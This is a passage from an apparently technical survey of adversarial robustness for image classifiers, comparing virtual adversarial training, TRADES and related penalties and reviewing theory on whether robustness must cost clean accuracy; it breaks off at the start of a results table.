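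Whitening rescales the data so that images vary about equally in every direction. Suppose that, before whitening, the images have a standard deviation of 5 along one direction, such as overall brightness, and 0.05 along another, such as a fine texture. A whitened length of 10 then corresponds to a pixel length of 50 along the first direction and 0.5 along the second, so no single pixel radius is equivalent to it. Whitening also changes which direction is worst, because the same whitened length allows a much larger change in brightness than in texture.

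The comparison is closer on SVHN, because Miyato and colleagues mention whitening only for CIFAR-10. Their SVHN radius was 2.5, or 3.5 with augmentation. If the pixel values span 1, these radii are about 1.5 and 2 times the greatest L2 length that TRADES allows for a perturbation. But they allow much larger changes to individual pixel values.

For DIRT-T, the size of the perturbation also depends on whether it comes before or after instance normalisation, which divides each colour channel by its standard deviation. Shu and colleagues describe this step as preprocessing but list it as a layer inside the network. Perturbing an image before normalisation gives an image with half the contrast roughly twice the perturbation after rescaling, whereas perturbing it afterwards gives every image the same amount.

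Anyone who reuses a published radius should check the preprocessing first. PyTorch Adapt's default radius of 8 equals the one Miyato's group used on whitened, augmented CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of that length changes every value by 0.14 if it spreads evenly, or about 37 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

### One power iteration or ten gradient steps

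Virtual adversarial training computes the direction of its perturbation from a gradient taken only 10⁻⁶ away from the image, so it may miss a direction that has little effect at that distance but a large effect further out.

Suppose that a two-class network has the score

$$z = 2 - a - 4b^2$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the changes to two inputs. At the image itself $z = 2$, and the first class has a probability of 0.88. The slope in $b$ is zero there, so $H$ registers only $a$. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, one power iteration returns $a = 1$ or $a = -1$, which changes the probability to 0.73 or 0.95 and leaves the answer the same. Changing $b$ by 1 in either direction would lower the probability to 0.12 and change the answer. More power iterations do not help, because they all take place at the same tiny distance. Miyato and colleagues found almost no difference between one, two and four iterations,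 but that test could not have revealed this kind of error.

TRADES recomputes the slope after each step. Its random start gives $b$ a tiny slope, but the search still moves $b by a full step because it uses only the sign of the gradient. With steps of a quarter of the radius, a search that first moves towards higher $a$ takes four steps to reach a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, where the probability is 0.05. A search that first moves towards lower $a$ ends near $a = -1$ and misses the change of answer. Ten steps can therefore fail as well, though another random start may succeed.

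Adding more gradient steps to an attack may not strengthen it much. Zhang and colleagues keep a public ranking of attacks on their released networks. On MNIST, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the TRADES network classified 96.07% of digits correctly under 40-step PGD and 95.60% under 1,000-step PGD. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy to 92.58%. This suggests mild gradient masking on MNIST, although Square Attack was much weaker than gradient-based attacks on the CIFAR-10 network. The strongest attack in the CIFAR-10 ranking left an accuracy of 52.92%, slightly below the 53.08% under AutoAttack.

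The search can use fewer steps during training. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019) compared two CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in the inner search. The first used seven steps of 2 brightness levels each, and the second used two steps of 8. The second network was largely as robust as the first.

Training with one-step attacks is riskier because it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero within a few epochs while accuracy under the one-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. *SORA* links this to the fixed length of the perturbation. In an overfitted network trained at 8/255, accuracy under one-step attacks was unexpectedly high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to resist perturbations of particular lengths without becoming smooth in between.

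SORA's remedy varies the step and uses curvature to limit it. If the slope of the loss along the attack direction falls to a fraction $v$ of its original value after a step of $\alpha_0$, a quadratic approximation puts the peak at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}$$

A fall to 75% therefore puts the peak at four times the original step. SORA draws a random step for each input between zero and the peak, up to a fixed maximum. This adds almost no computation, because training already computes a gradient at the perturbed image. SORA uses the quadratic approximation to set the length of the step, whereas virtual adversarial training uses it to set the direction.

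Virtual adversarial training also uses one gradient and a perturbation of fixed length, though its random starting direction adds some variety. Miyato and colleagues did not test it against strong attacks, and Zhang and colleagues left it out of their comparison of defences.

The search in virtual adversarial training does not distinguish a perturbation from its opposite, which in the logistic example gave a divergence of 0.018 instead of 0.022. An easy fix, which needs no label, is to compute the divergence for both and keep the larger one. Shadow, an independent library for semi-supervised learning, corrects for flipped perturbations by default.

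### Which prediction moves

Once the search has found a perturbation, training can reduce the divergence by changing the perturbed output, the clean output, or both. Virtual adversarial training holds the clean output constant, and independent implementations from Shadow and the Swiss research institute Idiap do this by blocking the gradient through it. TRADES holds the clean output constant during the search but lets the gradient change both outputs when updating the weights. VADA's equation uses the same weights for both outputs and does not specify whether either is held constant.

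To see what this changes, let $p$ be the clean output and $q$ the perturbed one. The gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ with respect to the score of class $k$ is

$$q_k - p_k \quad\text{for the perturbed image,}\qquad p_k\Big(\log\frac{p_k}{q_k} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\Big)\quad\text{for the clean image}$$

A perturbation changes the picture's probabilities from 0.7 for cat and 0.2 for dog to 0.4 and 0.5. On the perturbed image, gradient descent raises the cat score and lowers the dog score, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.3. Virtual adversarial training makes only this correction. TRADES also lowers the cat score on the clean image, with a gradient of magnitude 0.246, and raises the dog score there with one almost as large.

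If the picture really shows a cat, the cross-entropy with the label opposes this effect by raising the cat score on the clean image with a strength of 0.3. At a smoothness weight of 1, this is slightly stronger than the penalty's pull of 0.246. At a weight of 6, the penalty's pull is 6 × 0.246 = 1.48, and the network becomes less confident in the correct answer. This is only one picture, and real updates act on weights that all images share, but it gives a direct reason why a high weight in TRADES lowers confidence on clean images and can reduce accuracy on pictures near the boundary.

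Moving the clean output can also help. If the picture shows a dog, lowering the cat score and raising the dog score corrects the mistake, and a fixed clean output offers no such correction. The effect therefore depends on whether the clean prediction is right, which neither penalty measures.

### Cross-entropy or KL divergence

The TRADES paper uses cross-entropy to compare the two outputs, while the released code uses the KL divergence, as Helland and VanHoudnos point out. The difference between the two is exactly the entropy of the clean output:

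$$-\sum_k p_k\log q_k = \underbrace{-\sum_k p_k\log p_k}_{\text{entropy of } p} + \underbrace{\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

In the cat example, the cross-entropy is 1.218, of which 1.010 is entropy and 0.208 is KL divergence. The entropy does not depend on the perturbed image, so the cross-entropy and KL versions have the same worst perturbation and differ only in their weight updates.

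With cross-entropy, the TRADES penalty is therefore the smoothness penalty plus the conditional entropy. VADA applies the same sum to target images, and DIRT-T minimises it as its target loss. As written, the TRADES and DIRT-T penalties differ only in the norm and the choice of images. The common KL version of TRADES omits the entropy term and is closer to plain virtual adversarial training.

Helland and VanHoudnos also leave the entropy out of their analysis. They consider it redundant with the cross-entropy on the label because both make the network confident. But the entropy's effect is quite different from the KL divergence's. The table shows how strongly gradient descent on each term, per unit of weight, raises or lowers the clean scores in the cat example.

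| Term | Cat | Dog | Other eight classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | −0.246 | +0.225 | +0.021 |
| Entropy | +0.457 | −0.120 | −0.337 |
| Cross-entropy between outputs | +0.211 | +0.105 | −0.316 |

Adding the entropy reverses the direction of the gradient on the cat score, so the cross-entropy version makes the network more confident here, while the KL version makes it less confident. If the picture really shows a dog, the entropy opposes the label. The label lowers the cat score with a strength of 0.7, but the entropy, at a weight of 6, raises it with a strength of 2.74.

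The choice also affects how the penalty relates to boundary error. Suppose there are two classes, with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for the clean image and 0.49 and 0.51 for the perturbed one. The predicted class has changed, but the KL divergence is only

$$0.51\log\frac{0.51}{0.49}+0.49\log\frac{0.49}{0.51}\approx 0.0008$$

If the probability of the network's answer falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the answer stays the same, but the divergence is about 0.46. A small KL penalty therefore does not guarantee a small boundary error. It prevents changed answers only on images where the network is confident. For the cat picture, no perturbation can change the answer until the divergence reaches about 0.147, where cat and dog tie at 0.45 each.

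The cross-entropy between the two outputs does give a guarantee. For 0.51 and 0.49 it is about 0.694, and it can never be below log 2, or 0.693, when the most likely class changes. To see why with two classes, let the clean output favour the first class. For a fixed clean output, cross-entropy is lowest when the two outputs are equal and rises as they move apart. The perturbed output closest to the clean one that no longer favours the first class is an even split, and its cross-entropy is log 2 whatever the clean output is. The same minimum holds for any number of classes. Therefore

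$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} \le \frac{1}{\log 2}\;\mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\Big[-\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

This bound can be very loose. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability everywhere has a cross-entropy of 2.30 on every image, even though no perturbation changes its output. The bound also requires the true maximum over the ball, which ten gradient steps may not reach. Still, of the two versions, only the one in the paper, not the one in the code, bounds the boundary error.

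Zhang and colleagues mention virtual adversarial training only briefly, grouping it with three other regularisation methods and saying that the losses of all four lack theoretical guarantees. They explain how the TRADES objective differs from those of the other three, but not from that of virtual adversarial training. One difference they emphasise is that TRADES compares the clean output with the perturbed one, but virtual adversarial training does this too. Their point about guarantees is fair, but the KL penalty in their own code also lacks them.

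### Penalties on gradients, curvature and density

Nguyen, Le and colleagues, in *Particle-based Adversarial Local Distribution Regularization* (2022), present PGD training, TRADES, virtual adversarial training and VADA as special cases of a single penalty. It is based on the distribution of all adversarial examples in the ball instead of one worst case, though the user still has to choose the ball. The paper reports that this penalty outperforms PGD training and TRADES on robustness, virtual adversarial training on semi-supervised learning, and VADA on domain adaptation.

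Helland and VanHoudnos unify PGD training and TRADES by approximating both for a small ball. For PGD training, the loss is approximately

$$L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_q$$

where $q$ again denotes the dual norm. Penalising the gradient directly therefore approximates adversarial training without a search. If the first class is correct in the logistic example, the gradient term is 0.10 for an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 and 0.14 for the same ℓ∞ radius. The corresponding KL penalties are 0.02 and 0.039. The gradient term is proportional to ε and the KL penalty to ε², so halving the radius halves one and quarters the other. That is another reason why TRADES can use a weight well above 1.

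Helland and VanHoudnos compared these approximations with full adversarial training on CIFAR-10, training ResNet-18 networks for 15 epochs and testing each with 50-step PGD and up to ten restarts. TRADES was the most robust, closely followed by PGD training and one-step training. Networks trained with the gradient penalty or the eigenvalue-sum penalty were less robust than these but more robust than undefended networks, and had the lowest clean accuracy. The comparison is rough because the weights of the two approximate penalties differed greatly, and the eigenvalue sum does not bound the ℓ∞ penalty it was meant to replace. Still, the results suggest that measuring only at the image is a poor substitute for searching at a radius of 8/255. Helland and VanHoudnos also trained TRADES with a weight of 10,000, and that network classified every image as a ship.

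Zhang and colleagues also tested a network trained with a gradient penalty from 2017. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0%, and its clean accuracy was 95.34%, compared with 95.29% for an undefended network of the same design. The penalty apparently had hardly any effect at the weight they used, so this result does not show that gradient penalties fail in general.

A gradient penalty limits the slope of the loss at the image, and a curvature penalty limits how quickly that slope changes nearby. The matrix $H$ is itself a second derivative, so virtual adversarial training may look like a curvature penalty. But $H$ contains only first derivatives of the network's scores. The Hessian of the cross-entropy with the label is

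$$\nabla_x^2 L = H + \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla_x^2 z_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The last sum describes how the scores themselves curve. In the example with $z = 2 - a - 4b^2$, the entry of $H$ for $b$ is zero. If the first class is correct, the loss has a curvature of 0.95 along $b$, compared with 0.10 along $a$. A curvature penalty would therefore pick up the direction that power iteration misses. In a ReLU network, the scores are linear except at kinks, so the last sum is zero almost everywhere. To detect the kinks, a penalty has to compare gradients at points some distance apart.

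Other penalties are designed to keep the loss nearly linear throughout the ball, which makes a one-step attack accurate. *SORA* lists several, including one that favors gradients that point the same way at different points in the ball. SORA only monitors this alignment, by measuring the angle between the gradients at the start of the attack and at the perturbed image. In one run, the alignment began to collapse around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under one-step attacks and under PGD visibly diverged.

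All these penalties treat a direction as harmful if the network is sensitive to it. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, also take into account where images are common. Let $\rho(x)$ be the density of images and $f$ a single number derived from the network's output, such as the probability of the predicted class. TASER penalises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta f(x) + \nabla\log\rho(x)^\top\nabla f(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

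The Laplacian $\Delta f$ adds up the curvature of $f$ over all input directions. The other term measures how fast $f$ changes in the direction in which images become more common. If images lie near a thin surface, that direction points towards the surface, so the term discourages the output from changing as an input moves off the surface. It restricts changes along the surface much less, and that is where real images differ from one another. TASER needs no inner search, but it does need an estimate of the density's gradient, which a separate network can supply.

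Kozyra and Reinert first tested TASER without the Laplacian, on artificial data near a 39-dimensional sphere. This version reduced the average slope away from the sphere from 0.827 to 0.055, while the slope along the sphere hardly changed, from 6.217 to 6.117. On CIFAR-10 images with corruptions such as blur and noise, full TASER raised accuracy from 73.4% to 81.8%. An ordinary gradient penalty reached 81.4%, so the density information added little in this test.

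Kozyra and Reinert also added TASER to PGD training, TRADES and MART on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. Average robust accuracy rose by 6.3 points, and clean accuracy fell by half a point. For TRADES alone, TASER raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.4 points without augmentation but by only 1.3 with horizontal flips. With the full set of augmentations, it lowered robust accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 12.2. They suggest that the density estimate no longer matched the augmented images, but they did not test this explanation separately.

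## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

On CIFAR-10, raising the smoothness weight in TRADES makes a network more robust but less accurate on clean images. Any of four claims could explain this:

- No classifier is both robust and accurate on this task.
- Such a classifier exists, but the networks in use are too simple to represent it.
- The networks could represent it, but no method can learn it from the available images.
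- The images are sufficient, but present training methods miss it.

Each claim calls for a different response: accepting the cost, using a richer model, collecting more data, or improving the training.

### A task with an unavoidable conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task on which no classifier can be both robust and very accurate. It has four premises:

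1. The label $y$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability.
2. One strong input, $x_1$, equals the label with probability $p$, say 0.95, and otherwise has the opposite sign.
3. Each of $d$ weak inputs follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where η is small.
4. An attacker can change every input by up to $\epsilon = 2\eta$, and the correct answer remains $y$.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak inputs and η = 0.03. Each weak input has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses $x_1$, which is correct 95% of the time.

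But the attacker can shift every weak input by 0.06 towards the wrong class, which moves the mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The weak inputs then look exactly like those of the opposite class, and their average gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot reverse the sign of the strong input, which is 1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier with a clean error of at most δ has

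$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

To see why, let $a$ be the classifier's clean error rate when $x_1$ is correct and $b$ its clean error rate when $x_1$ is wrong. The overall clean error is $pa + (1-p)b$. After the attack, an input with a correct $x_1$ looks like a clean input from the opposite class whose $x_1$ is wrong. The classifier gives both the same answer, so its accuracy on the attacked inputs equals its error rate on the clean ones, $b$. Likewise, its accuracy on attacked inputs with a wrong $x_1$ is $a$. Its overall accuracy under attack is therefore $pb + (1-p)a$. Since $p$ is at least ½, this accuracy is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the clean error.

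With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A clean accuracy of 99% allows a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% allows at most 76%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ has 95% clean and robust accuracy. More data cannot help, because the bound covers every classifier, including the Bayes classifier. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a related result for models that classify a point using labelled examples given with it. Except in a special case, adversarial training leaves their clean error above the minimum by a constant amount, even with unlimited data.

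The fourth premise is the most doubtful one for images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. With one weak input and η = 3, the attack turns the point (−1, 3), with label +1, into (−1, −3), which is a typical member of class −1. The result is similar with 10,000 weak inputs, which after the attack typically favour the wrong class by odds of tens of millions to one, while a correct $x_1$ favours the right class by only 19 to one. Someone who saw only the attacked input would have good reason to give the "wrong" answer. In contrast, changing each pixel value of a cat photograph by at most 8/255 does not produce a typical photograph of a dog.

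The example still resembles real data in some ways. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s, standard training gave some weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding the other pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

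The effect on clean accuracy also varied with the amount of data and the radius. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, particularly on MNIST, which fits the large benefit of virtual adversarial training when labels are scarce. With all of MNIST and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, clean accuracy was 99.36%, compared with 99.31% for standard training. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% with standard training to 89.6% at a radius of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. At 8/255, mixing in an equal number of clean images raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

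### How far apart real classes are

A conflict like this requires classes that overlap or nearly touch, as they also do in Zhang and colleagues' interval example. Yang and colleagues tested whether real image classes come that close. They call classes $r$-separated if any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances they found between images with different labels. Restricted ImageNet sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs and birds.

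| Dataset | Between test and training images | Between training images | Usual radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The researchers left out a few images, such as an SVHN photograph that appears twice with different labels. Any two remaining images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, so their perturbation balls do not overlap.

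They then proved that if every possible image obeys such a separation, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Let $\mathrm{dist}(x, X_i)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest possible image of class $i$, and define

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, X_i)$$

The classifier picks the class with the smallest $f_i$. By the triangle inequality, moving $x$ changes its distance to any class by at most the distance moved, so $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. For an image of class $y$, $f_y$ is 0 and every other $f_j$ is at least 2. A perturbation shorter than $r$ changes each value by less than 1, so $f_y$ stays below 1, the others stay above 1, and the classifier still picks $y$.

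If a distance of 0.212 held for all CIFAR-10 images, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual radius, and the Lipschitz constant would be about 9.4. But separation in a finite sample does not show that the whole distribution is separated, because any finite set of distinct images is separated by some distance, even with random labels. Yang and colleagues tried random labels and found a smaller minimum distance than with the real ones, so the separation reflects something about the classes. They accept that images from different classes may be closer in the full distribution, but argue that such images must be rare because none appear in the test sets.

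The ℓ∞ norm also makes images look far apart. Two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, so even similar images can be well separated. And an image can be far from other classes without being near its own. The classifier in the proof is defined using every possible image of each class. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a new image of a cat may well be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat.

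To check that ordinary networks can represent a robust solution, Yang and colleagues trained some with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 100% of these images correctly when clean and 99.99% under attack. Using test images this way would invalidate a comparison of methods, but the result shows that ordinary networks can be both robust and accurate on the benchmark's own images, at least against the attack used. A conflict like the one in the artificial task therefore can't explain their low scores.

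### Overlapping classes and the length of the boundary

Some real classes probably overlap, since a sloppy digit can be either a 4 or a 9. If they do, no classifier is perfect even on clean images, so it makes more sense to ask how far robustness moves the decision boundary from that of the Bayes classifier.

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, showed that adversarial training with two classes is equivalent to minimising the ordinary error plus a penalty on the perimeter of the region assigned to a class. The decomposition behind TRADES gives the intuition, because its boundary error counts correctly classified images within ε of the boundary. For small ε, this error is about ε times the boundary's length, with each stretch weighted by the density of images there. Training can therefore lower it by shortening the boundary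 or by moving it to where images are scarce, which is where the cluster assumption places it. As ε shrinks to zero, adversarial training selects the classifier with the smallest perimeter among those tied for the lowest clean error, according to *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022).

Suppose the Bayes classifier assigns class 1 to a disc of radius $R$ in the plane. At the disc's edge the two classes are equally dense. Moving outwards, class 1 thins out at a relative rate $k$ per unit of distance, and class 0 becomes denser at the same rate. If the classifier uses a disc of radius $s$ instead, an attack succeeds on images of class 0 within $s + \epsilon$ of the centre and images of class 1 beyond $s - \epsilon$. Setting the derivative of this total with respect to $s$ to zero gives, for small ε,

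$$s \approx R - \frac{\epsilon}{kR}$$

The robust classifier uses a slightly smaller disc, which has a shorter edge. With $R = 1$ and $k = 2$, the boundary moves inwards by $ε/2$.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a general bound of this kind. They measure the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, the distance between the robust region $A_\epsilon$ and the Bayes region $A_0$ satisfies

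$$d(A_\epsilon, A_0) \;\le\; \begin{cases} C_0\sqrt{\epsilon} & \text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners}\\ C_1\,\epsilon & \text{if the Bayes boundary is smooth}\end{cases}$$

The theorem covers two-class problems and attacks bounded in any norm. It assumes that the class densities are continuous and that, near the boundary, the gap between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from it. This makes the Bayes classifier unique.

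An earlier result by two of the same researchers gave a rate of $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3{,}072$ and $\epsilon = 0.031$, that is 0.999, so the bound hardly shrinks, whereas $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is 0.18. But the constants still depend on $d$. For a smooth boundary, $C_1$ grows in proportion to $d$ when other properties of the data stay fixed, and $d\epsilon$ is about 95, while no two images are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. The theorem shows how the loss of accuracy behaves as the radius shrinks, but it gives no useful figure for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

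A small shift in the boundary reduces clean accuracy only slightly, because the two classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary and choosing the less likely one there adds few errors. If the boundary moves by a distance $t$, the extra clean error is roughly proportional to $t^2$, which is of order ε² for a smooth boundary and of order ε for one with corners.

This doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, because Morris and colleagues fix the data and let the radius become small, whereas the artificial task has a radius large enough to make the weak inputs look like those of the other class. The theorem shows only that the best classifier under attack stays close to the best one on clean images, not that it withstands most attacks. Morris and colleagues describe the earlier conflict as one among linear classifiers, but the proof above applies to any classifier.

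### Models that are too simple

The boundary in the theorem can take any shape, but a real model can represent only some boundaries. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity*, suggests that this limit could cause the trade-off. He assumes that robust and accurate image classifiers exist, since people seem to be examples, and gives tasks on which no simple classifier is both robust and accurate.

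In one task, each of $n$ inputs equals the label, −1 or +1, with probability 0.51 and otherwise has the opposite sign. A linear classifier can add up the inputs. With 100,000 inputs, the sum is about 2,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 316, so it almost never has the wrong sign. Random noise of up to ½ on every input hardly matters because it mostly cancels. But an attacker who can change every input by ½ can shift the sum by 50,000.

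The proof shows that every linear classifier has a robust error of at least about 11% at this radius, no matter how many inputs there are. Yet a robust solution is easy to describe: round each input to −1 or +1 before adding. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so robust error equals clean error, which is close to zero. The trade-off appears only among the simple classifiers. For those that add up some subset of the inputs, Nakkiran proves that

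$$(\text{robust error}) + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some positive constant γ. Using more inputs makes such a classifier more accurate, but also gives the attacker more to change.

Rounding is only a small addition to a linear classifier, so Nakkiran gives a second task in which robustness is much harder. The label is a complicated function of $n$ bits. The classifier sees the bits and one extra input, which encodes the label at a small magnitude. On clean data, the classifier can read the label from the extra input. If an attacker erases that input, the classifier has to compute the function from the bits, which may take time exponential in $n$.

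These tasks prove that simplicity can cause a trade-off, but not that it does so for images. Yang and colleagues found a case on MNIST where it probably does. They trained a small network with two convolutional layers and a larger one with four, measured robust accuracy with 10-step PGD at a radius of 0.1, and averaged the Lipschitz constant over test images.

| Training | Small: Lipschitz | Small: clean | Small: robust | Large: Lipschitz | Large: clean | Large: robust |
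|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 67.3 | 99.20 | 59.83 | 23.1 | 99.51 | 86.01 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 9.7 | 99.26 | 96.60 | 4.7 | 99.58 | 98.10 |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 7.8 | 98.96 | 96.66 | 2.1 | 99.57 | 98.54 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 2.9 | 97.54 | 93.68 | 1.4 | 99.59 | 98.73 |

Raising the weight from 3 to 6 made the small network smoother but lowered both its clean and its robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy on the training images also fell, to 97.5%, so it could no longer fully fit its own training data. The larger network became smoother and more robust with no loss of clean accuracy. A conflict between smoothness and accuracy that seems to come from the data can therefore disappear with a larger network.

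### Tasks that need too much data

A large enough network still has to learn the robust solution from examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* contains a "No Free Robustness" theorem, which shows that this can be impossible even when an accurate classifier is easy to learn. For any number $n$ of training examples, there is a family of tasks with three properties:

1. Each task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
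2. One simple learning method finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy on every task.
3. Every learning method has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the tasks, and guessing would give 50%.

The construction resembles Nakkiran's second task. All inputs but the last are −1 or +1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of them. The last input is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ. Its sign is enough for perfect clean accuracy, but an attacker can set this input to zero. The classifier must then apply the rule to the other inputs. Because the rule has no pattern, the labels of some combinations don't help predict the labels of the rest.

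With 50,000 training examples, as many as CIFAR-10 has, the proof needs only 23 inputs. The first 22 have about 4.2 million possible combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, a learner that does not know the rule is right half the time. A learner that knew the rule could be perfectly robust by ignoring the last input and rounding the others.

The paper also proves that a number of examples exponential in the input dimension $d$ is enough. If inputs lie between 0 and 1 and some classifier is robust at an ℓ∞ radius of δ, then a nearest-neighbour classifier can reach 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2 with $37\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^d$ examples. For CIFAR-10 images and δ/2 = 0.031, this number has nearly 3,800 digits.

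Morris and colleagues require even more data for their bounds to hold when training on a finite sample. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of examples must be at least

$$\epsilon^{-3d/2} \;\text{ for the } \sqrt{\epsilon} \text{ bound,} \qquad \epsilon^{-2d} \;\text{ for the } \epsilon \text{ bound}$$

and slightly more than this in the smooth case. With two inputs and ε = 0.1, that is around 1,000 and 10,000 examples. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 0.031, the numbers have about 7,000 and 9,300 digits. Morris and colleagues expect that $\epsilon^{-d}$ would be enough for a smooth boundary, which is still hopeless for images. ChatGPT 5.6 provided the first proof of a lemma that extends the finite-sample result to norms such as ℓ∞.

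Such numbers come from assuming almost nothing about the data. Real images have much more structure than an arbitrary rule, and robust accuracy on them improves noticeably with more data. But CIFAR-10, like the construction, contains faint signals that help predict the label but that a robust classifier cannot use, because a small perturbation can overwrite them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* splits the images into their principal components, which are directions in input space ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 left about 2% of the variation, yet a standard network trained on what remained reached about 85% accuracy. The last 1,024 components contain 0.02% of the variation, and a network trained on them alone reached 39% accuracy.

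The strongest components vary enough to survive an attack, but they generalise poorly. Networks given the first 16 alone fitted more than 99% of the training images but classified only about 43% of the test images correctly. Adding the weak components, while leaving out those in between, gave 86% clean accuracy but only 35% robust accuracy.

The robust networks in these experiments had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so some robustness could be certified without running an attack, here within an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Trained for long enough, they fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly and robustly, but did much worse on test images. One architecture reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss and 61.7% certified robust accuracy with another. The main obstacle therefore seems to be the combination of robustness and limited data, rather than a lack of capacity or the architecture's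 ability to generalise.

### Features that predict but do not survive an attack

Tsipras and colleagues call the strong input in their task a robust feature and the weak ones non-robust features. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested how much non-robust features matter in five medical tasks, using an experiment that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues designed in 2019:

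1. Train a network normally.
2. For each training image that it classifies correctly, choose a class at random and perturb the image by up to 4/255 until the network predicts that class.
3. Relabel the perturbed image with the chosen class.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

To a doctor, the new training set would look like the original images with random labels. Only the perturbations are systematically related to the labels. If a new network trained on this set does better than chance on ordinary images, it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in those images.

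The new networks beat guessing on all five tasks. On tissue images with nine classes, balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) was 59%, compared with 11% for guessing. For detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, it was 82%, compared with 50%.

Mouton and colleagues also trained networks with TRADES at a weight of 5, so that they would rely mainly on robust features. They tested these networks and normally trained ones on clean images and on images with corruptions such as blur, noise and altered contrast. The table shows balanced accuracy for two of the tasks, OctMNIST (retinal scans) and PathMNIST (the tissue dataset).

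| Dataset | Normal: clean | TRADES: clean | Normal: corrupted | TRADES: corrupted | TRADES: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 88.6 | 76.1 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| OctMNIST | 82.9 | 72.6 | 27.7 | 60.9 | 59.0 |

TRADES lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points on the five tasks, but raised accuracy on corrupted images on every task except pneumonia. Measuring only clean test accuracy can therefore exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust, if the images in use differ from the test images. However, the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the corruptions were artificial. Adding similarly corrupted images to the normal networks' training data might have narrowed the gap.

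The experiment confirms that non-robust features exist and help predict the class. It doesn't show that robust features are insufficient, since the networks trained with TRADES may not have learned every useful robust feature.

### What present training produces

Yang and colleagues examined how training methods fall short of the robust classifier that should exist. For each trained network, they searched the ball around every test image for the point with the highest ratio

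$$\frac{\|f(x) - f(x')\|_1}{\|x - x'\|_\infty}$$

and averaged the results. The top of the fraction adds up the changes in all the outputs, so this Lipschitz constant is not comparable with the constant per class used earlier. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD. A gap is the accuracy on training images minus the accuracy on test images.

| Training | Lipschitz | Clean | Robust | Clean gap | Robust gap |
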